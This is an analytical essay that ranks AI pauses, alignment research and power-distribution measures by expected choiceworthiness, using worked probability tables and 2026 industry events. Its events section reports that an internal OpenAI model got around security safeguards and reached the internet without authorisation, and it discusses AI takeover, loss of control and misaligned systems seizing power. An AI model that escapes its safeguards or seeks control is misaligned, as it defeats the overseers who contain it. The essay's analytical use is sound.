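# Ranking AI pauses, alignment research and power-distribution measures by expected choiceworthiness

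## What expected choiceworthiness is and what it ranks here

Funders who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Some fear that AI will kill everyone. Others expect people to survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems, and still others worry that a handful of people will use AI to rule everyone else indefinitely. Funders can support a pause, which is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable ("frontier") AI models, by one developer or by agreement among many. They can also support alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, or power-distribution measures, which are rules, institutions and technical safeguards that stop a small group from gaining lasting control through AI.

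A funder who doesn't know which fear is the right one can rank the three options by expected choiceworthiness, a method from moral philosophy. The funder gives each view of what matters a credence, which is a probability from 0 to 1 that the view is correct. They then score every option on every view, weight the scores by the credences and add them up for each option. The option with the highest total ranks first. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the inputs, starting with what "catastrophe" means.

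### Three definitions of catastrophe

Two definitions of existential risk, both by philosophers, dominate the literature. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2013 that an existential risk threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its "potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses the shorter "destruction of humanity's longterm potential", on the grounds that extinction also destroys that potential.

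Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys these and several alternatives. She finds extinction alone too narrow, because it could be about as bad if a nuclear war left survivors at subsistence level who never rebuilt, or if a totalitarian regime used advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Defining catastrophe as a loss of "potential" is also a problem if potential means the best future still possible. In one of her cases, a global dictatorship has roughly a 1% chance of falling and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so the dictatorship doesn't count as a loss of potential. Greaves prefers to speak of the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, with immediate painless extinction as the benchmark for losing all of it.

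For choosing among AI interventions, three positions matter:

- On the **extinction definition**, AI is catastrophic only if it ends humanity.
- On the **disempowerment definition**, permanent loss of human control to AI systems is as catastrophic as extinction.
- On the **curtailed-potential definition**, any permanent and drastic loss of the future's value is catastrophic, including rule by a few humans.

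The curtailed-potential definition is close to what Bostrom, Ord and Greaves have in mind. The disempowerment definition has no counterpart in Greaves's survey, and she would probably resist it. She argues that AI replacing humans as the dominant kind of being on Earth need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors were intelligent and sentient. Even replacement by AI without sentience might not be a catastrophe if that AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

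A dispute over a word cannot change what anyone should do. Two funders who both think a permanent dictatorship would be nine-tenths as bad as extinction should fund the same things, even if only one of them reserves the phrase "existential catastrophe" for extinction. But two funders who both accept Ord's definition may well end up funding different things if only one of them thinks that rule by AI systems would destroy humanity's potential.

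So each definition also has to serve as a value function, a statement of how bad each outcome is. A funder who holds the extinction definition in this sense assigns an enormous loss to extinction and nothing comparable to any other outcome. One who holds the disempowerment definition assigns a comparable loss to permanent AI control, but not to rule by a few humans, because some humans are still in charge. One who holds the curtailed-potential definition judges an outcome by how much value the future loses, whoever is in charge. Someone who says "existential" only of extinction to keep the vocabulary tidy, but dreads a permanent dictatorship just as much, therefore counts as holding the curtailed-potential definition.

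Reading the definitions this way also removes the need for a threshold. Greaves allows that "a large fraction" might mean 90% or 50%, but if every outcome has a number, nobody has to choose a cutoff. A loss of 40% counts as 40%, which gives one way to argue that catastrophe should not be the only concern. The value functions do assume that extinction would be enormously bad. This assumption is contested, and Greaves notes that it is less clear on theories that tie the badness of an outcome to its effects on particular people, or that give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness.

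### Doubts about value and doubts about fact

Someone can know every relevant fact and still not know what to do. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would cost people now and how much it would help people later, but doesn't know how to weigh one group against the other. An AI funder is unsure about facts, such as whether alignment research lowers the chance of an AI takeover, and about values, such as whether a takeover that left everyone alive would be as bad as extinction. Doubts about facts belong in the scores an option gets on each moral view, and doubts about values belong in the credences in those views.

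Mixing the credence in a definition with the probability of an event counts the same doubt twice. Suppose a grant for power-distribution measures would lower the chance of permanent rule by a small group by 2 percentage points, and the loss from such rule, on the curtailed-potential definition, is 100. The grant is worth 2 on that definition, so with a credence of 0.5 in the definition it adds 1 to the total. If the funder then cuts the credence to 0.1 because a seizure of power is unlikely, the grant adds only 0.2. The 2 points already took account of how unlikely a seizure is, because the grant cannot remove more risk than exists. The low probability of a seizure is also no evidence that it would be harmless, so the funder had no reason to cut the credence, and the grant's contribution is five times too small.

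In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) similarly argue that people who reject the method as too demanding are double counting. If a moral theory is implausibly demanding, that is a reason to have low credence in the theory, and it shouldn't count again as a reason against the method.

Some doubts are hard to classify as factual or moral. A funder may be unsure whether a future run by AI systems would be bad. The doubt might be about whether the systems would feel anything, which is a question of fact, or about whether human control matters even if they do, which is a question of value. The funder can include the doubt in the scores, or split one view into two and assign a credence to each. The total expected choiceworthiness is the same either way, as long as the funder counts the doubt only once and keeps the scale fixed.

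van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, objects to the whole order of work, in which each theory first ranks the options with the factual risks included and the credences come in at the end. Moral theories treat risk differently, he argues, and it isn't obvious what a follower of Kant should make of a 1% chance of using someone merely as a means. This is a fair objection in general. It has less force here, because the three definitions differ about how bad outcomes are and can share one treatment of risk. It would return if a funder also gave weight to, say, a right not to have AI risks imposed without consent.

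### The formula

Write $p_i$ for the credence in view $i$, and $CW_i(a)$ for the choiceworthiness of option $a$ on that view. Choiceworthiness, as MacAskill and colleagues use the term, is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The expected choiceworthiness of $a$ is then

$$EC(a) = \sum_i p_i \, CW_i(a)$$

For the three definitions, the choiceworthiness scores come from the value functions. Take the value $V_i(o)$ of each outcome $o$ on view $i$, multiply it by the probability of that outcome if the funder chooses $a$, and add:

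$$CW_i(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, V_i(o)$$

Doubt about facts sits in $P$, and doubt about which value function is right sits in $p_i$.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, has a small case that illustrates the formula. Jane is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming distant children is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. Suppose her fortune is 100 units. On each theory, a unit scores 5 if it goes to the cause that theory favours and 1 if it goes to the other.

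| Option | First theory (credence 0.6) | Second theory (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to deworming | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| All to soup kitchens | 100 | 500 | 260 |

Deworming wins by 80, and any split of the gift between the two causes scores somewhere between them. Now suppose that more is at stake in Jane's gift on the second theory, so that its scores triple to 300 for deworming and 1,500 for the soup kitchens. Deworming's expected score rises to 420 and the soup kitchens' to 660. Jane still thinks the first theory is more likely, but she should now give everything to the soup kitchens. They rank first once the second theory's scores are more than one and a half times their original size.

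The option with the highest expected choiceworthiness need not rank first on any single view. MacAskill and Ord describe a doctor, Susan, with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and half each would give them 49 apiece. Susan thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. Giving the whole vial to either patient has an expected score of 50. Splitting it scores 73.5, although it is only second best on both views. An AI funder could likewise end up with an intervention that doesn't rank first under any of the three definitions.

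### The analogy with ordinary risk

Kaczmarek and Lloyd set out the main argument for the rule in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*. Its first premise is that one should handle moral uncertainty the way one handles uncertainty about facts, and its second is that the right way to handle uncertainty about facts is to maximise expected value. The argument depends mostly on the first premise.

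In defence of expected choiceworthiness, MacAskill and Ord point out that people are unsure about propositions of all kinds, biological or not, contingent or necessary, and nobody changes decision theory from one kind to the next. It would be odd if moral propositions were the sole exception. Even if moral truths are necessary, it can still make sense to assign them probabilities. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also a necessary matter, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is. MacAskill and Ord also give the case of Sophie, who thinks it wrong to eat a person and isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might need to do a lot of work to find out which kind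 she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

The argument shows at most that moral and empirical uncertainty deserve the same treatment. MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that if a more risk-averse rule turns out to be right for ordinary gambles, it is also right for moral ones.

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the analogy. He denies that there is such a wrong as moral recklessness, and thinks that people who set out to avoid it would need an unattractive motive, which he calls "moral fetishism", a term from Michael Smith. Roughly, they would care about doing the right thing, whatever it might be, when they ought to care about the people and animals affected. He also gives a counterexample, which MacAskill and Ord discuss. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He won't enjoy the art, but he gives some small credence to the idea that appreciating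 beauty is good for him regardless. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking straight home. MacAskill and Ord reply that visiting the gallery would take up Bob's time. If he instead had two equally long routes home, and one passed fine buildings, it does seem that he should take that one.

The reply to the gallery case looks right. The fetishism charge is harder to assess, but it concerns the motives of the person deciding. It doesn't help a funder who has thought hard about the three definitions and is still unsure where to place a grant. Van de Poel makes a similar point against another critic, Brian Hedden, who argues that moral facts, unlike some ordinary facts, are always accessible in principle. Van de Poel replies that they may still be out of reach in practice, even for someone who takes morality seriously.

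Van de Poel's own objection, though, is that an expected choiceworthiness score is a poor way to justify a decision in public. In his example, a government unsure among three ethical theories compares pandemic policies, and a full lockdown scores 31 against 26 for each alternative. That total is a poor answer to citizens who ask why they must stay at home. A funder who publishes only totals has the same problem. Publishing the score on each view helps but doesn't fully meet the objection, because weighting by credence still obscures how the underlying reasons trade off.

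Kaczmarek and colleagues claim only that the analogy is still open to question, not that they have refuted it. They think moral uncertainty calls for a good compromise among theories, whereas expected value is a method for picking good gambles. Their intuition is that Jane should split her fortune 60 to 40, which maximizing expected choiceworthiness almost never allows, and they build a rival rule around that intuition. Their other objection is more serious if it holds. Outcomes at a casino can all be measured in dollars, but it is far from clear that moral theories share a common unit.

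### Two conditions

The rule has two requirements for the views it combines. First, each view must supply the sizes of the differences in value between outcomes, not just their order. "Extinction is worst, then AI control, then rule by a few" gives the funder nothing to multiply. The funder needs at least a rough judgement of the gaps, for instance that permanent rule by a few humans would lose four-fifths as much value as extinction. Philosophers call this an interval scale, and the standard example is temperature. The step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C, even though 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The zero point is arbitrary, so adding 50 to both of Jane's scores on one theory would change both totals by the same amount and would not affect her choice.

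Second, those differences must be comparable across views. Jane's second theory gave scores of 100 and 500, and then 300 and 1,500. Within that theory the two pairs mean the same thing, because scores on an interval scale can be multiplied by any positive number, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Yet expected choiceworthiness ranks deworming higher with the first pair and the soup kitchens higher with the second. Something outside the theory therefore has to set how its units compare with those of her other theory.

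MacAskill and Ord concede that they find no existing account of how to set the exchange rate between moral theories completely plausible, and that the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness doesn't apply where two theories can't be compared. They suspect this may be true of total and average utilitarianism, which rank populations by the sum of welfare and by its average. But they think some comparisons are easy. For example, utilitarianism and a variant that ignores only Richard Nixon's welfare agree about the value of everyone else's, which fixes the exchange rate between them.

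The three definitions of AI catastrophe look closer to the Nixon case. All of them count extinction as a catastrophe but differ on what else counts, so extinction could serve as the common unit. The equal-stakes scale builds on that agreement by treating each definition's catastrophe as equally bad, but this is still an assumption. One funder may hold the extinction definition because of the people now alive who would die, while another holds the curtailed-potential definition because of the vast number who might live later. The second could reasonably say that far more is at stake. A rule for putting such rival numbers on one scale is called a normalization, and philosophers have proposed several that give different answers.

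## The example: four outcomes, three interventions and their assumed effects

This example uses small whole numbers, chosen so that each of the three definitions favours a different intervention. The numbers are not estimates from any study, and the example is not evidence that the definitions disagree in practice about where a funder's money should go. That depends on how closely the real effects resemble the assumed ones. Readers with other beliefs about AI can substitute their own numbers and redo the calculations.

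### The four outcomes

Every future in the example ends in exactly one of four outcomes. The baseline is the probability of each outcome if the funder spends nothing on the three interventions.

| Outcome | What happens | Baseline probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI ends humanity | 10% |
| Loss of control | People survive, but AI systems permanently decide what happens | 15% |
| Lock-in | A few humans permanently rule everyone else | 20% |
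| Open future | None of these | 55% |

Loss of control often means something milder than this. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), it occurs as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, even if they could shut it down the next day. In the example, it means that humanity as a whole loses control permanently. This could happen through a revolt by the machines, or people might gradually hand over important decisions because competitors are doing the same or because they trust the systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also considers how AI might erode humanity's control gradually. The 15% covers both routes.

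Lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Permanent AI control would also fit that definition, but the example uses the word only for rule by a few humans. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. A coup in one country wouldn't be enough for that, since no government today has that much power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power isn't the same as permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts the second from the first has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. So the 20% is the chance of a rule that nobody can undo, which must be lower than the chance of a coup or a monopoly.

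An open future is not necessarily good. It may contain wars and a great deal of waste, as long as people can still recover from them.

### The assumed effects

The funder spends the same amount on one of the three interventions. The entries are changes from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Extinction | Loss of control | Lock-in | Open future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
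| Alignment research | −1 | −3 | +2 | +2 |
| Power-distribution measures | +1 | 0 | −4 | +3 |

The last column follows from the other three, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. After a pause, for instance, the probabilities are 8%, 14%, 22% and 56%. A change of two percentage points is far more than an ordinary grant could achieve, but dividing every entry by a thousand would not change any of the rankings.

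A pause lowers the risk of extinction because it gives researchers more time to make each generation of AI safe before someone builds the next. This is the basic case for restraint in Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A pause also lowers the risk of losing control, both because researchers have more time to prevent it and because people hand decisions to AI more slowly when the systems improve more slowly. It raises the risk of lock-in because halting development across rival countries may require a single merged AI project, or one dominant military power to enforce the halt.

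All three signs are open to dispute. *AI pause will likely backfire* challenges the two reductions, arguing that a pause would confine alignment researchers to weaker models and make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls the sign of certain kinds of restraint on lock-in "quite unobvious", since a slower pace might also give societies time to protect their checks and balances. He worries mainly about international enforcement. A company that drops out of the race does little to centralise power, so +2 is probably too pessimistic for that kind of pause. The link from centralisation to lock-in has other support. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively guesses that merging the Western projects would be bad because it would concentrate power, although it finds the overall balance very unclear.

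Alignment research lowers the risk of extinction because a system that pursues the aims its developers intended is less likely to kill everyone while pursuing some other aim. It lowers the risk of losing control more than anything else in the table does, because it is meant to prevent AI systems from taking power for aims nobody gave them. It raises the risk of lock-in because a would-be ruler with dependable AI relies less on soldiers and officials, who might refuse to go along.

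*The Alignment Trap* similarly argues that well-aligned AI could free repressive governments and exploitative companies from the limits of human organisations. 80,000 Hours suggest that people who fear that an AI system is misaligned may be less willing to use it to seize power, because it might turn on them. Alignment research would weaken this deterrent. But some alignment work, such as auditing a model's objectives, makes it harder for anyone, human or AI, to tamper with those objectives. A grant that paid only for such audits might well deserve a minus sign in the lock-in column.

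Power-distribution measures raise the risk of extinction because sharing powerful AI widely could give more people the means to make biological weapons. They leave the risk of losing control unchanged because competition among more developers tempts them to skimp on safety, but transparency rules and audits offset this by helping to catch misaligned systems. The measures lower the risk of lock-in, which is their purpose.

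Setting that last reduction at 4 points assumes that money has a large effect in a neglected field. 80,000 Hours know of only a few dozen people working on extreme power concentration driven by AI, and as of September 2025 they knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. They also warn that such work can backfire. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The +1 for extinction also depends on the measure, since protecting whistleblowers gives nobody new access to dangerous capabilities.

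With so many effects running both ways, it may be impossible to know the signs. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, questions whether people can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative without being arbitrary. That would be a serious problem for a funder trying to fill in the table from evidence, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which takes the table as given.

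### From effects to choiceworthiness

Each definition counts some of the four outcomes as catastrophes. Give those outcomes a value of −1 and the others 0. An option's choiceworthiness is then minus the probability of catastrophe. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the scores can start from the baseline, which leaves a simple sum:

$$CW_i(a) = -\sum_{o \in C_i} \Delta P(o \mid a)$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of outcomes that are catastrophic under definition $i$, and $\Delta P(o \mid a)$ is the entry for option $a$ and outcome $o$ in the table of effects. The result is how much the option reduces the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points.

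On the disempowerment definition, only extinction and loss of control count, and together they start at 25%. Alignment research lowers extinction by 1 point and loss of control by 3, so the total falls to 21% and the score is 4. It also adds 2 points of lock-in, but these don't count because humans are still in charge. On the curtailed-potential definition, all three bad outcomes count, and together they start at 45%. Power-distribution measures add 1 point of extinction and remove 4 of lock-in, so the total falls to 42% and the score is 3.

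| Definition | Pause | Alignment research | Power-distribution measures | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2 | 1 | −1 | Pause, alignment, power distribution |
| Disempowerment | 3 | 4 | −1 | Alignment, pause, power distribution |
| Curtailed potential | 1 | 2 | 3 | Power distribution, alignment, pause |

A negative score means that the intervention does worse than leaving the money unspent, so someone certain of the extinction or disempowerment definition should refuse to fund power-distribution measures even if nothing else were available. Someone certain of the curtailed-potential definition would rank the options in the reverse of the order that the extinction definition gives. Their scores equal the gains in the open-future column, because they count every other outcome as a catastrophe.

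Setting every definition's catastrophe at −1 puts the scores on the equal-stakes scale. A different scale would not change the ranking within each row, but it could change how much the row counts in the total.

The word "disempowerment" can cause confusion here. 80,000 Hours describe extreme power concentration as the political disempowerment of almost all humans, which seems right in ordinary English. But a reader who counts rule by a few humans as disempowerment, and considers it as bad as extinction, has in effect adopted the third value function. Their scores are 1, 2 and 3, so they should rank power distribution first.

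### What the model leaves out

The example crudely scores each outcome as either a total catastrophe or no catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, and that many interventions can improve the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk. The curtailed-potential definition is meant to include partial losses, but the example counts rule by a few as a total loss.

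This shortcut affects the ranking. Suppose rule by a few loses a share $w$ of what extinction would lose. On the curtailed-potential definition, a pause then scores $3 - 2w$, alignment research $4 - 2w$ and power-distribution measures $4w - 1$, so power distribution comes first only if $w$ is above five-sixths. If rule by a few is nine-tenths as bad as extinction, power distribution scores 2.6 and alignment research 2.2. If it is four-fifths as bad, alignment research comes first, by 2.4 to 2.2. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been, which would keep power distribution first. But that is a guess, and the ranking is sensitive to it.

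The example also treats AI control and human rule as equally bad on the curtailed-potential definition. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. Greaves doubts that replacement by AI must be a catastrophe. If permanent AI control were only half as bad as extinction, a pause and alignment research would each score 0.5 on this definition, while power-distribution measures would stay at 3.

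No outcome in the model is worse than extinction. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to do evil things out of sadism or revenge, and a permanent regime run by sadistic or vengeful people could be worse than extinction. Lock-in should then have a value below −1 in some cases. A funder who takes this possibility seriously has a reason to prevent lock-in that the scores don't include.

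The example also leaves out interactions. Carlsmith's main reason for slowing AI development is to give alignment research more time, so funding both might achieve more than their separate effects combined. It might achieve less if the pause kept alignment researchers away from the models they needed to study. The outcomes can also affect one another. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who attempted a coup with AI would have to trust the AI to carry it out, and would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. If so, measures that prevent coups would also lower the risk of losing control, and the 0 in the table should be a negative number.

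The assumed effects are for a single block of spending, and the model doesn't include diminishing returns. If every block cut the risk of lock-in by 4 percentage points, five blocks would reduce it from 20% to zero, which is implausible. Early spending presumably does the most good. The scores are therefore useful for choosing which option should get the first block, but not for dividing a large budget.

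Finally, equal spending may produce very unequal progress. A grant can pay researchers directly, whereas an international pause requires governments to reach an agreement and then keep it. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and more so about restraint between rivals such as the United States and China, but he thinks a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. Even when success is unlikely, he says, the expected value of additional effort is what matters. A campaign with a one in four chance of securing a pause that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2% would reduce that risk by an expected 2 points, which is the −2 in the table. The model assumes that the funder has already adjusted for the chance of success. It also leaves out drawbacks beyond the money spent, such as a longer wait for the benefits of safe AI.

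## If catastrophe means extinction: the case for putting a pause first

In the example, a funder who is certain that catastrophe means extinction ranks a pause first, with a score of 2 against 1 for alignment research and −1 for power-distribution measures. The pause leads by only one percentage point, so a fairly small correction could move it out of first place.

### Why extinction, and why a pause

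People who think that only extinction is catastrophic can argue that losing control of the future is bad, but far less bad than everyone dying, because of what each person would lose. If AI kills everyone, more than eight billion people lose the rest of their lives. Under a permanent dictatorship, or under AI systems that make every important decision, people could still raise children, have friends and enjoy their work. Most people in history had no say in who ruled them, and hardly anyone thinks those people would have been just as well off dead.

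The extinction definition has to rest on the value of lives lived under someone else's control. It can't rest on extinction being more permanent than a regime, because the example counts only rule that lasts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a prominent case for stopping AI development in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they regard superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as almost certain doom, and they want nations to ban advanced AI altogether. Bostrom notes that others think a much lower risk would justify an indefinite moratorium, and ask whether it wouldn't be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation. The example also uses a 1-in-10 risk as its baseline.

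A pause looks like the surest protection against extinction because an AI system cannot kill anyone if nobody has built it, and this holds whichever part of the alignment problem turns out to be the hardest. Alignment research protects people only if it succeeds, and developers may not find out whether it has until the dangerous system is running.

That certainty lasts only as long as the pause does. Once development resumes, the risk is lower only if somebody used the time well. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he thought a pause pointless in 2023 for this reason. The models of that time could not deceive anyone to a significant degree or act coherently in the world, he writes, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn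 a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A funder who pays for this kind of pause therefore relies on someone else to pay for the research.

### Three kinds of pause

Different kinds of pause lower the risk in different ways. A developer that pauses alone gains time to make its next model safer and harder to steal, but its rivals' models are no safer, and the rivals may overtake it. Anthropic also hopes for an indirect benefit, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s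 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which induces others to do the same, and that its safety standards are still woefully inadequate. If he is right, the example a cautious leader sets may not make up for its speeding up the race.

In a coordinated slowdown, developers wait together, so none loses its place by being careful, but each has to trust that the others are waiting. Amodei's plan therefore begins with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees and can check what a company is doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that even a purely American slowdown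 would hold China back somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal.

An enforced international moratorium would also bind developers who would never pause voluntarily. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban advanced AI systems, the computing infrastructure for them, and research into better algorithms. The ban on research makes sense because better algorithms might let a hidden project manage with fewer computers. Their treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom thinks they want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A moratorium that held would lower the risk more than either of the other two, but it needs by far the most political agreement.

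### What companies did in 2026

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei published his first essay the same month, with a link to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

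They didn't necessarily endorse the same thing. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. That would do little to address the risk of extinction. The model that got past OpenAI's safeguards was internal, so withholding it from customers would not have stopped it.

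On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that the halt was partial, because smaller-scale research continued. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

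Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses any frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. His proposals would also let the authorities block training of any model that lacks adequate safeguards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

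Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He is rejecting a general stop, but a deliberate six-week delay is still a pause in the broad sense that includes slowdowns.

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. This amounts to a pause of no fixed length for any developer that cannot demonstrate adequate safeguards.

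The year's events show that a leading company can interrupt its most important work for weeks and survive. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after the company joined the stock market. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

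The evidence for anything longer or wider is much weaker. President Trump rejected a slowdown after the first essay, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

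None of this shows that the risk of extinction fell. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The delay was probably real, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing of 26 October, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. But estimating its effect on risk would require knowing what the reassigned engineers achieved that they wouldn't have achieved otherwise, and what Anthropic's rivals did in the meantime. The delay was also only six weeks, while Amodei's claim was about a year or two. The 2 points that the example gives a pause are therefore still an assumption.

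### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so people now alive have a great deal to lose from waiting. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery is also risky, and the total risk grows the longer the patient goes without it.

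His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching with a probability $x$ of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

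A temporary pause is different because it only delays the benefits. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when progress falls between these extremes, towards the slow end.

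He also thinks researchers would learn fastest once they had the actual system to study, so under many of his assumptions the best plan is to move quickly towards human-level AI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. On that view, a pause today would come too early. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn enough from today's models to make a slowdown worthwhile. The two disagree mainly about how much today's less dangerous systems can help researchers understand dangerous ones.

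In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. But Bostrom limits his conclusions to the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He also cites his own 2003 work, in which he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if all possible future people counted.

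The cost of delay is easy to add to the example. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means 62 million deaths, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all of them from the day it arrived, then each year of delay costs the living as much as 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. With an expected delay of $T$ years, the score for a pause becomes

$$2 - 0.75\,T$$

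Alignment research scores 1 and, on the simplest assumption, delays nothing. The pause therefore loses first place once its expected delay exceeds 16 months, and it becomes worse than doing nothing once the expected delay exceeds 32 months. The expected delay, $T$, accounts for the chance of failure, so a campaign with a one in four chance of winning a four-year pause has a $T$ of one year. These limits are too strict, because new treatments take time to test and to reach people. If superintelligence prevented only half the deaths, both limits would double.

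Someone who counts only extinction as a catastrophe could ignore the calculation, since deaths from cancer and old age don't end humanity. But the argument for that definition began with what each living person stands to lose, and people who die waiting for a cure lose the same thing. A funder could instead care about extinction because of all the people who might live later. A few years' delay then hardly matters compared with the whole future, but it becomes harder to explain why only extinction counts, since a permanent tyranny could ruin those later lives too. The remaining position, that it matters whether future humans exist but hardly matters how they live, is consistent, but I suspect few funders hold it.

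### Whether a pause makes lock-in more likely

The example assumes that a pause raises the chance of permanent rule by a few humans by 2 percentage points. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues the opposite. "Post-alignment problems" are the dangers that remain even if AI systems do what their developers intend, including coups, the gradual concentration of power, misuse, the mistreatment of AI systems and serious moral mistakes. Solving one leaves the others, and a single failure could ruin the future. A global moratorium would give people more time to work on all of them.

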